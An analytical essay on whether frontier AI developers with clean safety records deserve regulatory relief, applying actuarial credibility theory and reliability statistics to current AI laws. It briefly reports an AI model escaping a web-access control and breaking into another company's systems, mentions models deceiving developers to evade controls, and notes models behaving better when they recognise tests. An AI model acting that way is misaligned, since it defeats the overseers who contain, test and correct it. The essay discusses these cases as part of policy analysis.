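# Can a clean safety record justify regulatory relief for frontier AI developers?

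## What relief for a clean record would mean

Insurers commonly base a customer's premium partly on that customer's own history of claims, a practice actuaries call experience rating. In motor insurance, for example, a driver who goes years without a claim pays less than one who crashes repeatedly. Some regulators similarly inspect firms with good records less often. The same treatment could extend to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. But the losses people most fear from these companies are rare and enormous, so an unsafe company may be almost as likely as a safe one to go a few years without causing one.

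Suppose a developer has released frontier models for five years with no serious incident on record. It asks its regulator for an audit every three years instead of every year, and its insurer for a lower premium. A competitor with two incidents on its record would get neither. Regulatory relief in this sense is lighter treatment that only some firms receive, and this developer's claim to it rests entirely on its history.

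### Forms of relief and meanings of "clean"

A lower insurance premium is the mildest relief the developer could ask for. Every safety duty stays in place, and an insurer that misjudges the developer pays for the mistake, at least up to the policy limit. Less frequent audits save the developer fees and staff time, but they also give the regulator fewer chances to notice that a careful company has become careless. Where a government examines models before release, a developer with a good record could get a faster review, which is worth a lot to a company racing its competitors to market. A higher threshold is a larger concession, because it would exempt the developer's models from a duty until they passed some greater level of computing power or capability. The developer could also ask for protection from liability, such as a cap on damages or a legal presumption that it took reasonable care,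 but then the victims would bear the loss if the regulator had misjudged the developer.

"Clean" is no more precise than "relief". It might mean that the developer has caused no catastrophe. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). By that standard, a developer could have many smaller safety incidents and still have a clean record.

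"Clean" might also mean having no reported incidents, which depends on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model bypassed an internal mechanism for keeping it off the web, then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On a plain reading of the statute, a breach like that, with nobody hurt and damage below the billion-dollar threshold, would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

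A third meaning is that the developer has broken no rules. A company that missed a filing deadline but harmed nobody would not have a clean record in this sense, while one that had a serious incident could still have one if it reported the incident promptly and stayed within the law. The regulator's choice of meaning could therefore change which of two developers has the cleaner record.

### What the rules require now, and what lightens them

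Three American states had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes it as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports.

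Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must address whether the developer substantially complied.

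The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply with the safety duties of the EU AI Act. A developer that signs it must fully assess a model's risks before putting the model on the market, and must use criteria fixed in advance to decide whether those risks are acceptable. It must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

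Federal policy in the United States relies on voluntary participation by developers. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

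On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (or White House Accord on Super Intelligence). By Deutscher's account, it calls for developers to have internal controls on their models, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor to verify them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

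All of these regimes exempt some developers or lighten their duties, mostly based on size and computing power. SB 53 applies only to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heavier duties apply only to those whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, considering who is at the frontier and who is well resourced. The Illinois law also applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The European threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations, and the Code allows simpler compliance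 for small and medium-sized firms.

SB 53 also allows narrow relief for developers that meet equivalent federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal standard at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer that meets it then satisfies the law's incident-reporting section, though the rest of the law still applies.

Several proposals rely on outside assessment. DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license independent verification organizations and large developers would hire them for audits. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea, which also underlies California's SB 813. These organizations would examine a developer's compliance rather than count the years since its last incident.

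An appendix to the European Code contains the nearest thing to relief for a good record. A developer may treat a model as a "safe reference model" if the model has passed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it, or if it was on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A second model can then qualify as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks (within a negligible margin), and no known difference between the two materially raises the risk. Kodama and Chen point out that this second model needs no external evaluator.

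*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three models of decreasing size. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of its work will be on Opus.

For an older model, an uneventful time on the market arguably replaces part of a formal assessment. But the relief applies to the model, and the appendix sets no test of the developer's own history. The relief also doesn't cover a new model that is materially more capable than the last, which is where the developer in the example would most want it. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped.

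Neither SB 53 nor Executive Order 14409 reduces a developer's duties because of a good safety record. The law firms' accounts of the New York and Illinois laws mention no such provision, and neither do the accounts of the Joint Commitment or of the federal and Virginia proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine state, European and voluntary frameworks. It lists differences in the operators, model sizes and risks they cover and in how they define catastrophe, but does not list a developer's past conduct.

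Under current rules, a developer's record can increase its penalties or obligations but not reduce them. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the European Code, a serious incident or a near miss can oblige a developer to reassess its safety framework ahead of the yearly schedule.

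The administration agreed a voluntary framework with the leading companies in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), but had still not released the text in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it favours developers with good records. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists makes a related complaint that the government has set no criteria for choosing the order's "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to covered models.

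### The argument for relief

Since the law offers so little precedent, the developer's request has to stand on its own reasoning. That reasoning needs five premises.

1. The record separates safer developers from riskier ones. Five clean years must be clearly more probable for a safe developer than for a risky one, or they are no reason to treat the two differently.
2. The losses seen so far are evidence about the losses that matter. Minor collisions and fatal crashes plausibly share causes, such as speeding. Someone has to show that an AI company's everyday failures and a catastrophe share causes too.
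3. What was recorded is what happened. An empty file can also mean that nobody looked, or that somebody looked and kept quiet.
4. The future system resembles the past one. A driver of forty is much the same driver at forty-one, whereas a developer's next model may be able to do things that none of its earlier models could.
5. Relief saves more than it risks. The savings are fees, staff time and earlier releases. Against them stands the harm that a lighter regime might let through, and also some lost knowledge. SB 53 aims to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain, so a developer excused from its reporting duties would add less to the evidence on which later decisions depend.

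How much the argument depends on each premise varies with what the developer wants and what it means by "clean". A discount on insurance for small, frequent claims hardly depends on the second premise, because the insurer is pricing the same sort of loss it has already observed. A lighter duty to guard against catastrophe depends on all five. If "clean" means free of catastrophe, the second premise is nearly automatic, but the first is hard to defend, since almost any developer could show the same record. Counting reported incidents gives a regulator more evidence, but it makes the argument depend more on the second and third premises.

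### Rate, exposure, prior and likelihood ratio

The first premise is a claim about probability, and stating it properly takes four terms. A rate is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of activity the record covers. A convenient unit of exposure is the driver-year for drivers and the developer-year for AI companies, so five developers over two years make ten developer-years. A prior is what someone believes about the rate before seeing the record. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the record is under one hypothesis than under another.

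Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of careful and careless drivers. Careful drivers average one claim every 20 years (0.05 a year), and careless drivers average one every five years (0.2 a year). The insurer's prior for a new customer is therefore even odds. This customer has driven for five years without a claim, an exposure of five driver-years. If claims arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in t years is e^(−λt), which is 0.78 for a careful driver and 0.37 for a careless one. A careful driver is thus about 2.1 times as likely to have this record, and that figure is the likelihood ratio.

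Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives new odds of 2.1 to 1, or a 68% chance that the customer is careful. The insurer's estimate of this customer's claims falls from 0.125 a year to about 0.098, so a discount of roughly a fifth would be fair.

Now suppose the insurer asks about fatal crashes, and that a careful driver causes one in 4,000 years of driving and a careless driver one in 1,000, so the careless driver is again four times as dangerous. The probability of five years without a fatal crash is 0.999 for the careful driver and 0.995 for the careless one. The likelihood ratio is 1.004, and the chance that the customer is careful rises from 50% to 50.1%. The record should barely change the insurer's estimate of this driver's risk of killing someone, whatever that estimate was before.

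## How much weight one developer's record deserves

The insurer of the careful and careless drivers knew both crash rates in advance. Real insurers rarely know that much. They know the average for a group of customers and the record of one customer, and they have to decide how far to move from the average towards the record. Actuaries express that decision as a credibility factor, Z, which runs from 0 to 1:

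estimated rate = Z × customer's own observed rate + (1 − Z) × group average

A developer that has never caused a catastrophe has an observed rate of zero, so its estimated rate is (1 − Z) times the group average, where Z is the weight given to its own record. If Z is 0.05, the insurer should expect 5% fewer catastrophes from this developer than from an average one.

### How many events make a record reliable

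Credibility theory began in workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work. In *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?* (1914), the actuary Albert Mowbray asked how many workers an insurer had to observe before it could rely on the accident costs it saw. In his worked example, he wanted a 90% probability that the number of accidents would fall within 10% of its most probable value. He used a hypothetical table for California, in which 5.52% of workers suffered a temporary disability each year and 0.06% died. To meet his standard, he needed 4,605 workers for disabilities and 448,264 for deaths. Those groups would have roughly 250 to 270 disabilities or deaths, respectively, in a year. The standard therefore requires a certain number of accidents, and an insurer must observe far more workers to reach that number when accidents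 are rare.

Later actuaries stated the requirement directly as a number of claims. If claims arrive independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With m expected claims, the standard deviation is √m. For large m the distribution is close to a normal curve, so 90% of the time the count lands within 1.645√m of m. An actuary who wants that margin to be no more than 5% of m needs

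1.645√m ≤ 0.05m, or m ≥ (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

A record of that size has "full credibility", meaning Z = 1. Longley-Cook noted in *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (1962) that actuaries often used 1,082 as their standard, although the choice of 90% and 5% was arbitrary. At 99% and 2.5%, the standard would be 10,623. For smaller records, the usual rule is to divide the record's size by the standard and take the square root to get Z, according to the Actuarial Community's open textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018).

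Drivers who average one claim every ten years produce 1,082 claims in 10,820 driver-years, which an insurer with 11,000 customers collects in a year. If each frontier developer averaged one catastrophe per 100 years, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, full credibility would take 108,200 developer-years. One developer's expected number of catastrophes over five years would be 0.05, so Z would be √(0.05/1,082), or about 0.007. The clean record would earn a discount of less than 1%.

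That result is too harsh to be conclusive, because the calculation leaves out how much developers differ. It measures only how much chance can change a count, which is why the actuary Arthur Bailey called the method "limited fluctuation" credibility. The method suits an insurer that wants stable premiums when it revises the rate for a whole state. Mowbray also warned against using his test for industries such as coal mining and blasting, where the risk of catastrophe is high.

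### Balancing a firm against its group

In *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), Whitney considered how an insurer should set the rate for a single employer. A machine shop with no history should pay the average rate for machine shops. Once it has a history, the insurer has both the group average and the shop's own record to go on, and the two generally differ. An unusually good record could only be luck if all machine shops were equally dangerous, but it would more probably reflect a safer shop if they differed widely. The weight the record deserves therefore depends on its length and on how much true accident rates vary within the group.

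Whitney's formula was Z = Pn/(Pn + K), where P is the group's accident rate, n is the firm's exposure and K is a constant. The product Pn is the number of accidents an average firm of that size would have. Whitney saw no use for such a formula in fire insurance, because fires are so rare that one customer's record is "of little evidential value".

The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann gave the formula its modern form in *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), without assuming any particular distribution of losses. Let W be the average variance within firms, meaning how much a typical firm's results vary from year to year by chance. Let V be the variance between firms, meaning how much their true rates differ. An insurer that gives weight Z to an n-year record makes two kinds of error. Luck in the record adds Z²W/n to the expected squared error, and the real differences that the insurer ignores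 add (1 − Z)²V. The sum is smallest when

Z = n/(n + k), where k = W/V.

A longer record averages out more of the luck, so Z rises with n. With a larger W, one firm's good years could more easily be luck, so Z falls. A larger V makes the group average a poorer guide to any one member, so Z rises. The constant k is the number of years at which the firm's own record and the group average deserve equal weight.

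The careful and careless drivers average 0.05 and 0.2 claims a year. For Poisson counts, the variance within each driver equals that driver's rate, so W is the average of the two rates, 0.125. Each rate is 0.075 from that average, so V is 0.075², or about 0.0056. That makes k about 22 years and the discount for five clean years 18%. This is close to the fifth that Bayes' rule gave, and differs slightly because Bühlmann's formula is a straight-line approximation to Bayes' rule. For fatal crashes, k is about 4,400 years and the discount for five clean years is 0.1%.

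For Poisson counts the formula can also take a more revealing form. Let μ be the average rate, and let c be the standard deviation of the true rates divided by that average. Then W = μ and V = c²μ², so

k = 1/(c²μ).

Making an event ten times rarer makes k ten times larger, which weakens a developer's case for relief. But k is inversely proportional to the square of c, so a clean record can still carry substantial weight for a rare event if the firms differ enough relative to their average.

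Actuaries have mostly kept catastrophes out of credibility calculations. Whitney's theory excluded them by assumption, and the insurers' committee he worked for left out the part of any catastrophic loss above a certain point. Zhao and Poudyal (2023), in *Credibility Theory Based on Winsorizing*, replaced the most extreme losses with the value at a chosen percentile, so that a few of them would not distort the estimate. Bühlmann's formula also works only if W and V are finite, which is doubtful for the cost of catastrophes, though not for their number.

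### Two groups with the same average

The gamma-Poisson model, standard in motor insurance, makes the effect of the spread easy to calculate. Each developer has catastrophes independently at its own rate λ, which stays constant over the period (a strong assumption when its AI models keep changing). Across developers, the rates follow a gamma distribution with density proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−βλ) and mean α/β. A smaller shape α means more unequal rates, and β is the prior weight in years.

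The chance of n clean years at rate λ is e^(−λn). Multiplying the density by this gives λ^(α−1)e^(−(β+n)λ), which is another gamma distribution with β + n in place of β. The average rate therefore falls from α/β to α/(β + n), a discount of n/(n + β). This is Bühlmann's formula with k = β, which is exact here. If the developer has had x catastrophes in those n years, the estimate becomes (α + x)/(β + n).

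| Group | Average rate per year | Shape | Prior weight | Estimate after five clean years | Discount | Estimate after one event in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary claims | 10% | 1 | 10 years | 6.7% | 33% | 13.3% |
| Developers, moderate spread | 1% | 1 | 100 years | 0.95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Developers, extreme spread | 1% | 0.1 | 10 years | 0.67% | 33% | 7.3% |

The figures for drivers are fairly realistic. *About the Justification of Experience Rating* (Schiegl, 2010) cites two published examples with shapes of about 1.1 and prior weights of 6.5 and 7.7 years. With those values, five years without a claim would earn a discount of roughly 40%.

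Both groups of developers have the same average rate, but the same clean record earns a 5% discount in one and a 33% discount in the other. The extreme group's discount matches the drivers', even though its catastrophes are a tenth as frequent as the drivers' claims. This is the best statistical case for relief, since it shows that a record without a catastrophe can mean a lot even when catastrophes are rare.

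However, the differences have to be very large. Even in the moderate group, the riskiest tenth of developers have rates above 2.3% a year, more than twenty times those of the safest tenth, which are below about 0.1%. Five clean years earn only 5% because most of the risky developers would also get through five years without a catastrophe. In the extreme group, half the developers would cause less than one catastrophe in 17,000 years. About 6% have rates above 5% a year, and they account for nearly two-thirds of the expected catastrophes.

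A simpler group with the same average and variance has one dangerous developer, with a catastrophe rate of 11% a year, for every ten that never cause a catastrophe. A dangerous developer has a 58% chance of going five years without a catastrophe, so a clean five-year record lowers the probability that a developer is dangerous from 9% to between 5% and 6%.

Whether real developers are this unequal depends on what would cause a catastrophe. If the cause is carelessness that most companies avoid, such as leaving model weights almost unprotected, a few companies might account for most of the risk. If the cause is a weakness common to all frontier models, developers would have similar rates of catastrophe, and a clean record would hardly distinguish one from another.

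A developer that argues for the extreme spread should also accept that a single catastrophe in five years would raise its estimated rate from 1% to 7.3%. In the moderate group, the rate would rise only to 1.9%. Even the 33% discount is smaller than some of the relief a developer might want. For example, auditing every three years instead of every year cuts the number of audits by two-thirds, while the estimated risk has fallen by only one-third.

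### Estimating the differences between developers

So the discount depends on a spread that someone has to measure. Bühlmann noted at the end of his 1967 paper that nobody had yet worked on estimating W and V from data. Actuaries have since developed methods, but these need many customers and a fair number of claims.

Motor insurers have both. *An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience of a Single Private Passenger Car* (Bailey and Simon, 1959) used data from virtually every insurance company in Canada, sorted by how long each driver had gone without an accident. The Actuarial Community's textbook works through a smaller example with 2,000 policyholders over five years, of whom 923 had no claims, 682 had one, and the rest had between two and five. The observed claim rates vary more than luck alone would explain, and the excess is the estimate of V. That estimate gives a k of about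 15.5 years, so five clean years earn a discount of 24%.

The same approach works for some rare events when there are enough groups to compare. Regulators and drug companies have for two decades used William DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson method to find unexpected side effects in reports about medicines. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) explains that his prior can be estimated precisely because the data cover thousands of combinations of a drug and an adverse event. It also warns that treating an estimated prior as known understates the uncertainty, though the effect was negligible in DuMouchel's applications.

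The problem is much worse with only a handful of developers. Suppose there are five, each with five years and no catastrophe. The observed average and variation are both zero, so the textbook's estimates of W and V are also zero, and k is zero divided by zero. A few events might not help much. In another of the textbook's examples, one policyholder has three claims over three years and another has six, and the estimate of V is negative, which is impossible for a variance. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they pool a few small trials. *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (2018) considers the extreme case in which no patient on a given treatment had the event in any of the trials.

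Clean records barely help distinguish between the two groups of developers in the table. The probability that a developer has no catastrophe in n years is (β/(β + n))^α. The probability that five developers all go five years without one is therefore 78% with the moderate spread and 82% with the extreme spread. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so the five records barely favour the extreme spread, which gives a 33% discount, over the moderate one, which gives 5%. The choice of prior therefore in effect determines the discount.

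A supporter of relief can reply that experts could estimate the spread, and actuarial practice supports this. Whitney called the spread "the most difficult question of all" and concluded that insurers would have to set K by judgment. In an earlier paper also titled *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1966), Bühlmann defended "informed underwriting judgment" for cases where the insurer cannot analyse its portfolio. He argued that insurers make more successful decisions when they state their beliefs about an uncertain quantity than when they decline to judge it. Likewise, a regulator that refuses any discount because the spread is unknown is in practice making the judgment, probably wrong, that developers are all alike.

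But insurers can rely on their initial judgments more safely than a regulator of AI developers can. Longley-Cook quotes Arthur Bailey's account of how underwriters price a new form of insurance: they start with differing opinions, settle on a rate, and consider how much to change it when claims data arrive. Bailey added that a rating bureau revises thousands of rates fairly often, so it can accept errors in single rates as long as they cancel out overall. A regulator of five developers has few other decisions to offset a mistake, and it would take a catastrophe to provide the evidence that corrects its initial judgment.

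Relying on expert judgment also means that the developer's discount depends partly on the expert's beliefs, not just on its record. Given the same clean record, an expert confident in the moderate spread would give a discount of 5%, one confident in the extreme spread would give 33%, and one who considers the two equally plausible would give about 19%. An insurer can reasonably act on such an opinion because it pays for its own mistakes. A regulator considering a lighter safety duty would need to scrutinize the expert's reasons for believing in a large spread at least as closely as the record.

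Other industries might supply the missing data instead. Engineers already borrow evidence this way. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) estimates how often sources of electricity suddenly disconnect from the grid. Many had no recorded disconnections in four years, but a rate of zero would be physically unreasonable, so the analysis uses a gamma prior for each source's type of technology, such as nuclear or wind. The estimate for a power link with 53 recorded disconnections comes mostly from its own record, while the estimate for a wind farm with none comes mostly from the prior.

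A wind farm can be grouped with other wind farms, but it is much less clear that AI developers belong in a class with nuclear operators or chemical plants. Longley-Cook observed that fire data from Oregon deserve less credibility in Pennsylvania, and that pooling companies which operate differently does not give a more credible overall rate. He did allow that pooling could help establish the relative differences between subgroups. That suggests a better version of the proposal, in which regulators borrow only c, the relative spread between good and bad operators, and not the other industry's average rate.

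They would still need an average catastrophe rate for AI developers, because k = 1/(c²μ). Suppose the borrowed value of c is 1. If developers average one catastrophe per 1,000 years, a developer with five clean years gets a discount of 0.5%. If they average one per 20 years, the discount is 20%. Developers in the far more dangerous industry would thus get the larger discount, though their estimated rate after the discount would still be 4% a year.

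Experts who believe that developers differ greatly presumably have some idea of the causes, such as the security around model weights or the testing before release. A regulator could examine these directly at each company. Whitney favoured a similar approach for small employers, whose accident records meant little. Under this approach, called schedule rating, the insurer sets the premium by inspecting the workplace and lowers it as soon as the employer puts the plant in good condition. Whitney measured size by the expected number of accidents, so a frontier developer with an expected 0.05 catastrophes in five years would count as very small, whatever its revenue.

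## What years without a catastrophe can show

A credibility factor compares one developer's record with the average for its group. A regulator deciding whether to lighten a safety duty may care more about whether the developer's absolute chance of causing a catastrophe is low enough. A clean record puts an upper limit on that chance, but frontier developers have so little exposure that the limit is very high.

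### The rule of three

As with the drivers' claims, the probability of no catastrophe in n developer-years is e^(−λn) if catastrophes are independent and the rate λ is constant. At a high enough rate, a clean record becomes so improbable that a statistician would reject that rate. The usual cut-off is a probability of 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After n clean units of exposure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

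If six developers each go four years without a catastrophe, their 24 clean developer-years put an upper bound of about 12% a year on each developer's catastrophe rate. At that rate, the six together would cause a catastrophe roughly every 16 months. One developer with five clean years can only rule out rates above 60% a year. Supporting a rate of one in 1,000 a year takes about 3,000 clean developer-years, which would take six developers 500 years to collect.

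The true rate could be a thousand times lower than the bound and the record would look the same, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that this kind of 95% confidence means only that a rate above the bound would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because a probability for the rate itself requires a prior.

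Counting conversations instead of years does not lower the bound on next year's catastrophes, even though a developer's models hold an enormous number of conversations. Suppose they have held a billion a year for five years without a catastrophe. The bound is then three catastrophes per five billion conversations. For another billion conversations next year, that comes to 0.6 catastrophes, the same as the bound for five developer-years. If use is growing, the bound for next year is higher.

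Five clean years do little to distinguish a developer with a catastrophe rate of 0.1% a year from one with a rate of 1%. The first has a 99.5% chance of such a record and the second has a 95.1% chance, so the record favours the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. A regulator who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 51%. It would take about 330 clean developer-years to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1, but a single catastrophe in the five years would favour the higher rate by almost 10 to 1.

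### Why failure-free running cannot prove very high reliability

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago in aviation, where a commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor could conclude from a long test without failures. They used the gamma-Poisson model, with a prior chosen to represent complete ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

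t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and an assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. By the same reasoning, a developer with five clean years has an even chance of another five. The calculation assumes no prior knowledge, which is unrealistic for AI developers, but it isolates what the record contributes by itself. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that very high confidence has to come mostly from what the assessor believed before the test.

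In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways to shorten the wait. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six programs and found that, even if the trend held perfectly, removing the last necessary bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only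 about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that failures are independent at such low rates would take as much testing as the method was meant to avoid. An AI developer that multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards to arrive at a tiny risk faces the same problem, since the safeguards may share a weakness.

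A limit of one catastrophe per 1,000 developer-years is about a hundred times less demanding than the aviation requirement. But airlines build up flight hours quickly because they fly thousands of aircraft, while six frontier developers add only six developer-years each year.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades and judged that its basic message still held. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and cheaper computing has moved it by making very long simulated tests possible. With enough simulated testing, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is trustworthy.

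### How much evidence a clean test contains

AI developers can also run tests far faster than they can accumulate years. In red-team evaluations, testers try to get harmful outputs from a model, and a developer may present a run with no harmful outputs as evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strong that evidence is. She compares an elevated harm rate p_u with an acceptable rate p_s. After n independent trials without harm, the likelihood ratio is

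Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

The elevated rate is in the numerator, so the further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence of safety. Kaur reports evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Her main example has 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and an acceptable rate half the elevated one.

| Elevated rate per prompt | Bits from a clean result, for the acceptable rate | Bits from one harmful output | Rate favoured by one harmful output |
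|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.779 | 2.772 | Acceptable |
| 0.5% | 1.882 | 0.879 | Acceptable |
| 0.1% | 0.375 | 0.625 | Elevated |
| 0.01% | 0.038 | 0.963 | Elevated |
| 0.001% | 0.004 | 0.996 | Elevated |

If the elevated rate is 1%, testers should expect about five harmful outputs from 520 prompts. Seeing none favours the acceptable rate by almost 14 to 1, and even a single harmful output favours it, because one is fewer than expected. If the elevated rate is 0.001%, a clean result is nearly certain under both hypotheses and hardly distinguishes them. A clean result and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is 1.33 per 1,000 prompts. The clean result is the stronger evidence at higher rates and the weaker at lower ones. With ten times as many prompts, this threshold would be ten times lower.

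Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety, a completely clean result sets the ceiling. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds in favour of the acceptable rate if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

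Kaur's trials are test prompts, not company-years. If a model gives no harmful answers on a benchmark, that result puts an upper bound on how often it would answer similar prompts harmfully. For 520 prompts, the bound is about 0.6% by the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The result does not bound how often the developer causes a catastrophe, or even how often the model misbehaves with real users, whose prompts may be quite different.

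The formula also applies to developer-years, because it assumes only independent trials with a constant rate. Suppose the acceptable rate is again half the elevated one. Five clean developer-years are then stronger evidence for the acceptable rate than five with one catastrophe are for the elevated rate, but only if the elevated rate is above about 14% a year. Kaur also derives how much evidence a decision needs from how bad each possible error would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds between rates of 0.1% and 1%, and considers wrongly granting relief 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing it. The record must then be at least 100 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one, which takes about 510 clean developer-years.

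Her warnings about independence also apply here. If a benchmark's prompts come in families of 25, and results within each family have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Similarly, if six developers use much the same training methods and safeguards, their combined 24 years count as fewer than 24 independent years.

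Kaur's analysis suggests that testing models can provide stronger evidence than waiting for clean years to accumulate. If a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign would favour the acceptable model by 9 to 1. Favouring a 0.1% catastrophe rate over a 1% rate that strongly would take about 240 clean developer-years. These success rates are invented for illustration, and testers would have to measure the real ones, starting with how often the campaign succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous capability. If the model being tested recognises the test and behaves better than usual, the result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

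### Combining a clean record with a strong prior

A developer with good independent evidence of safety can make a stronger argument than one relying almost entirely on its safety record. Conservative Bayesian inference can be used to calculate how much stronger. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "we are 90% sure this system has no dangerous fault". Many complete prior distributions fit such a statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to the question at hand.

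Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply the method to software that may have no faults at all. In their approach, good engineering practice is evidence that dangerous faults are absent, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. Let P be the prior probability that a developer's systems contain no fault capable of causing a catastrophe. If they do contain one, let y be their chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe anyway. After five clean years, the probability of another five is

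[P + (1 − P)y²] / [P + (1 − P)y].

Nobody knows y, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. The result is higher when y is close to 0, because the clean years would already have ruled the fault out, and when y is close to 1, because the fault would hardly matter. When P is 50%, the result is lowest at a y of about 0.41.

| Prior probability of no fault | Worst-case risk over five years, with no record | Worst-case risk over the next five years, after five clean ones |
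|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 98% | 2% | 0.5% |

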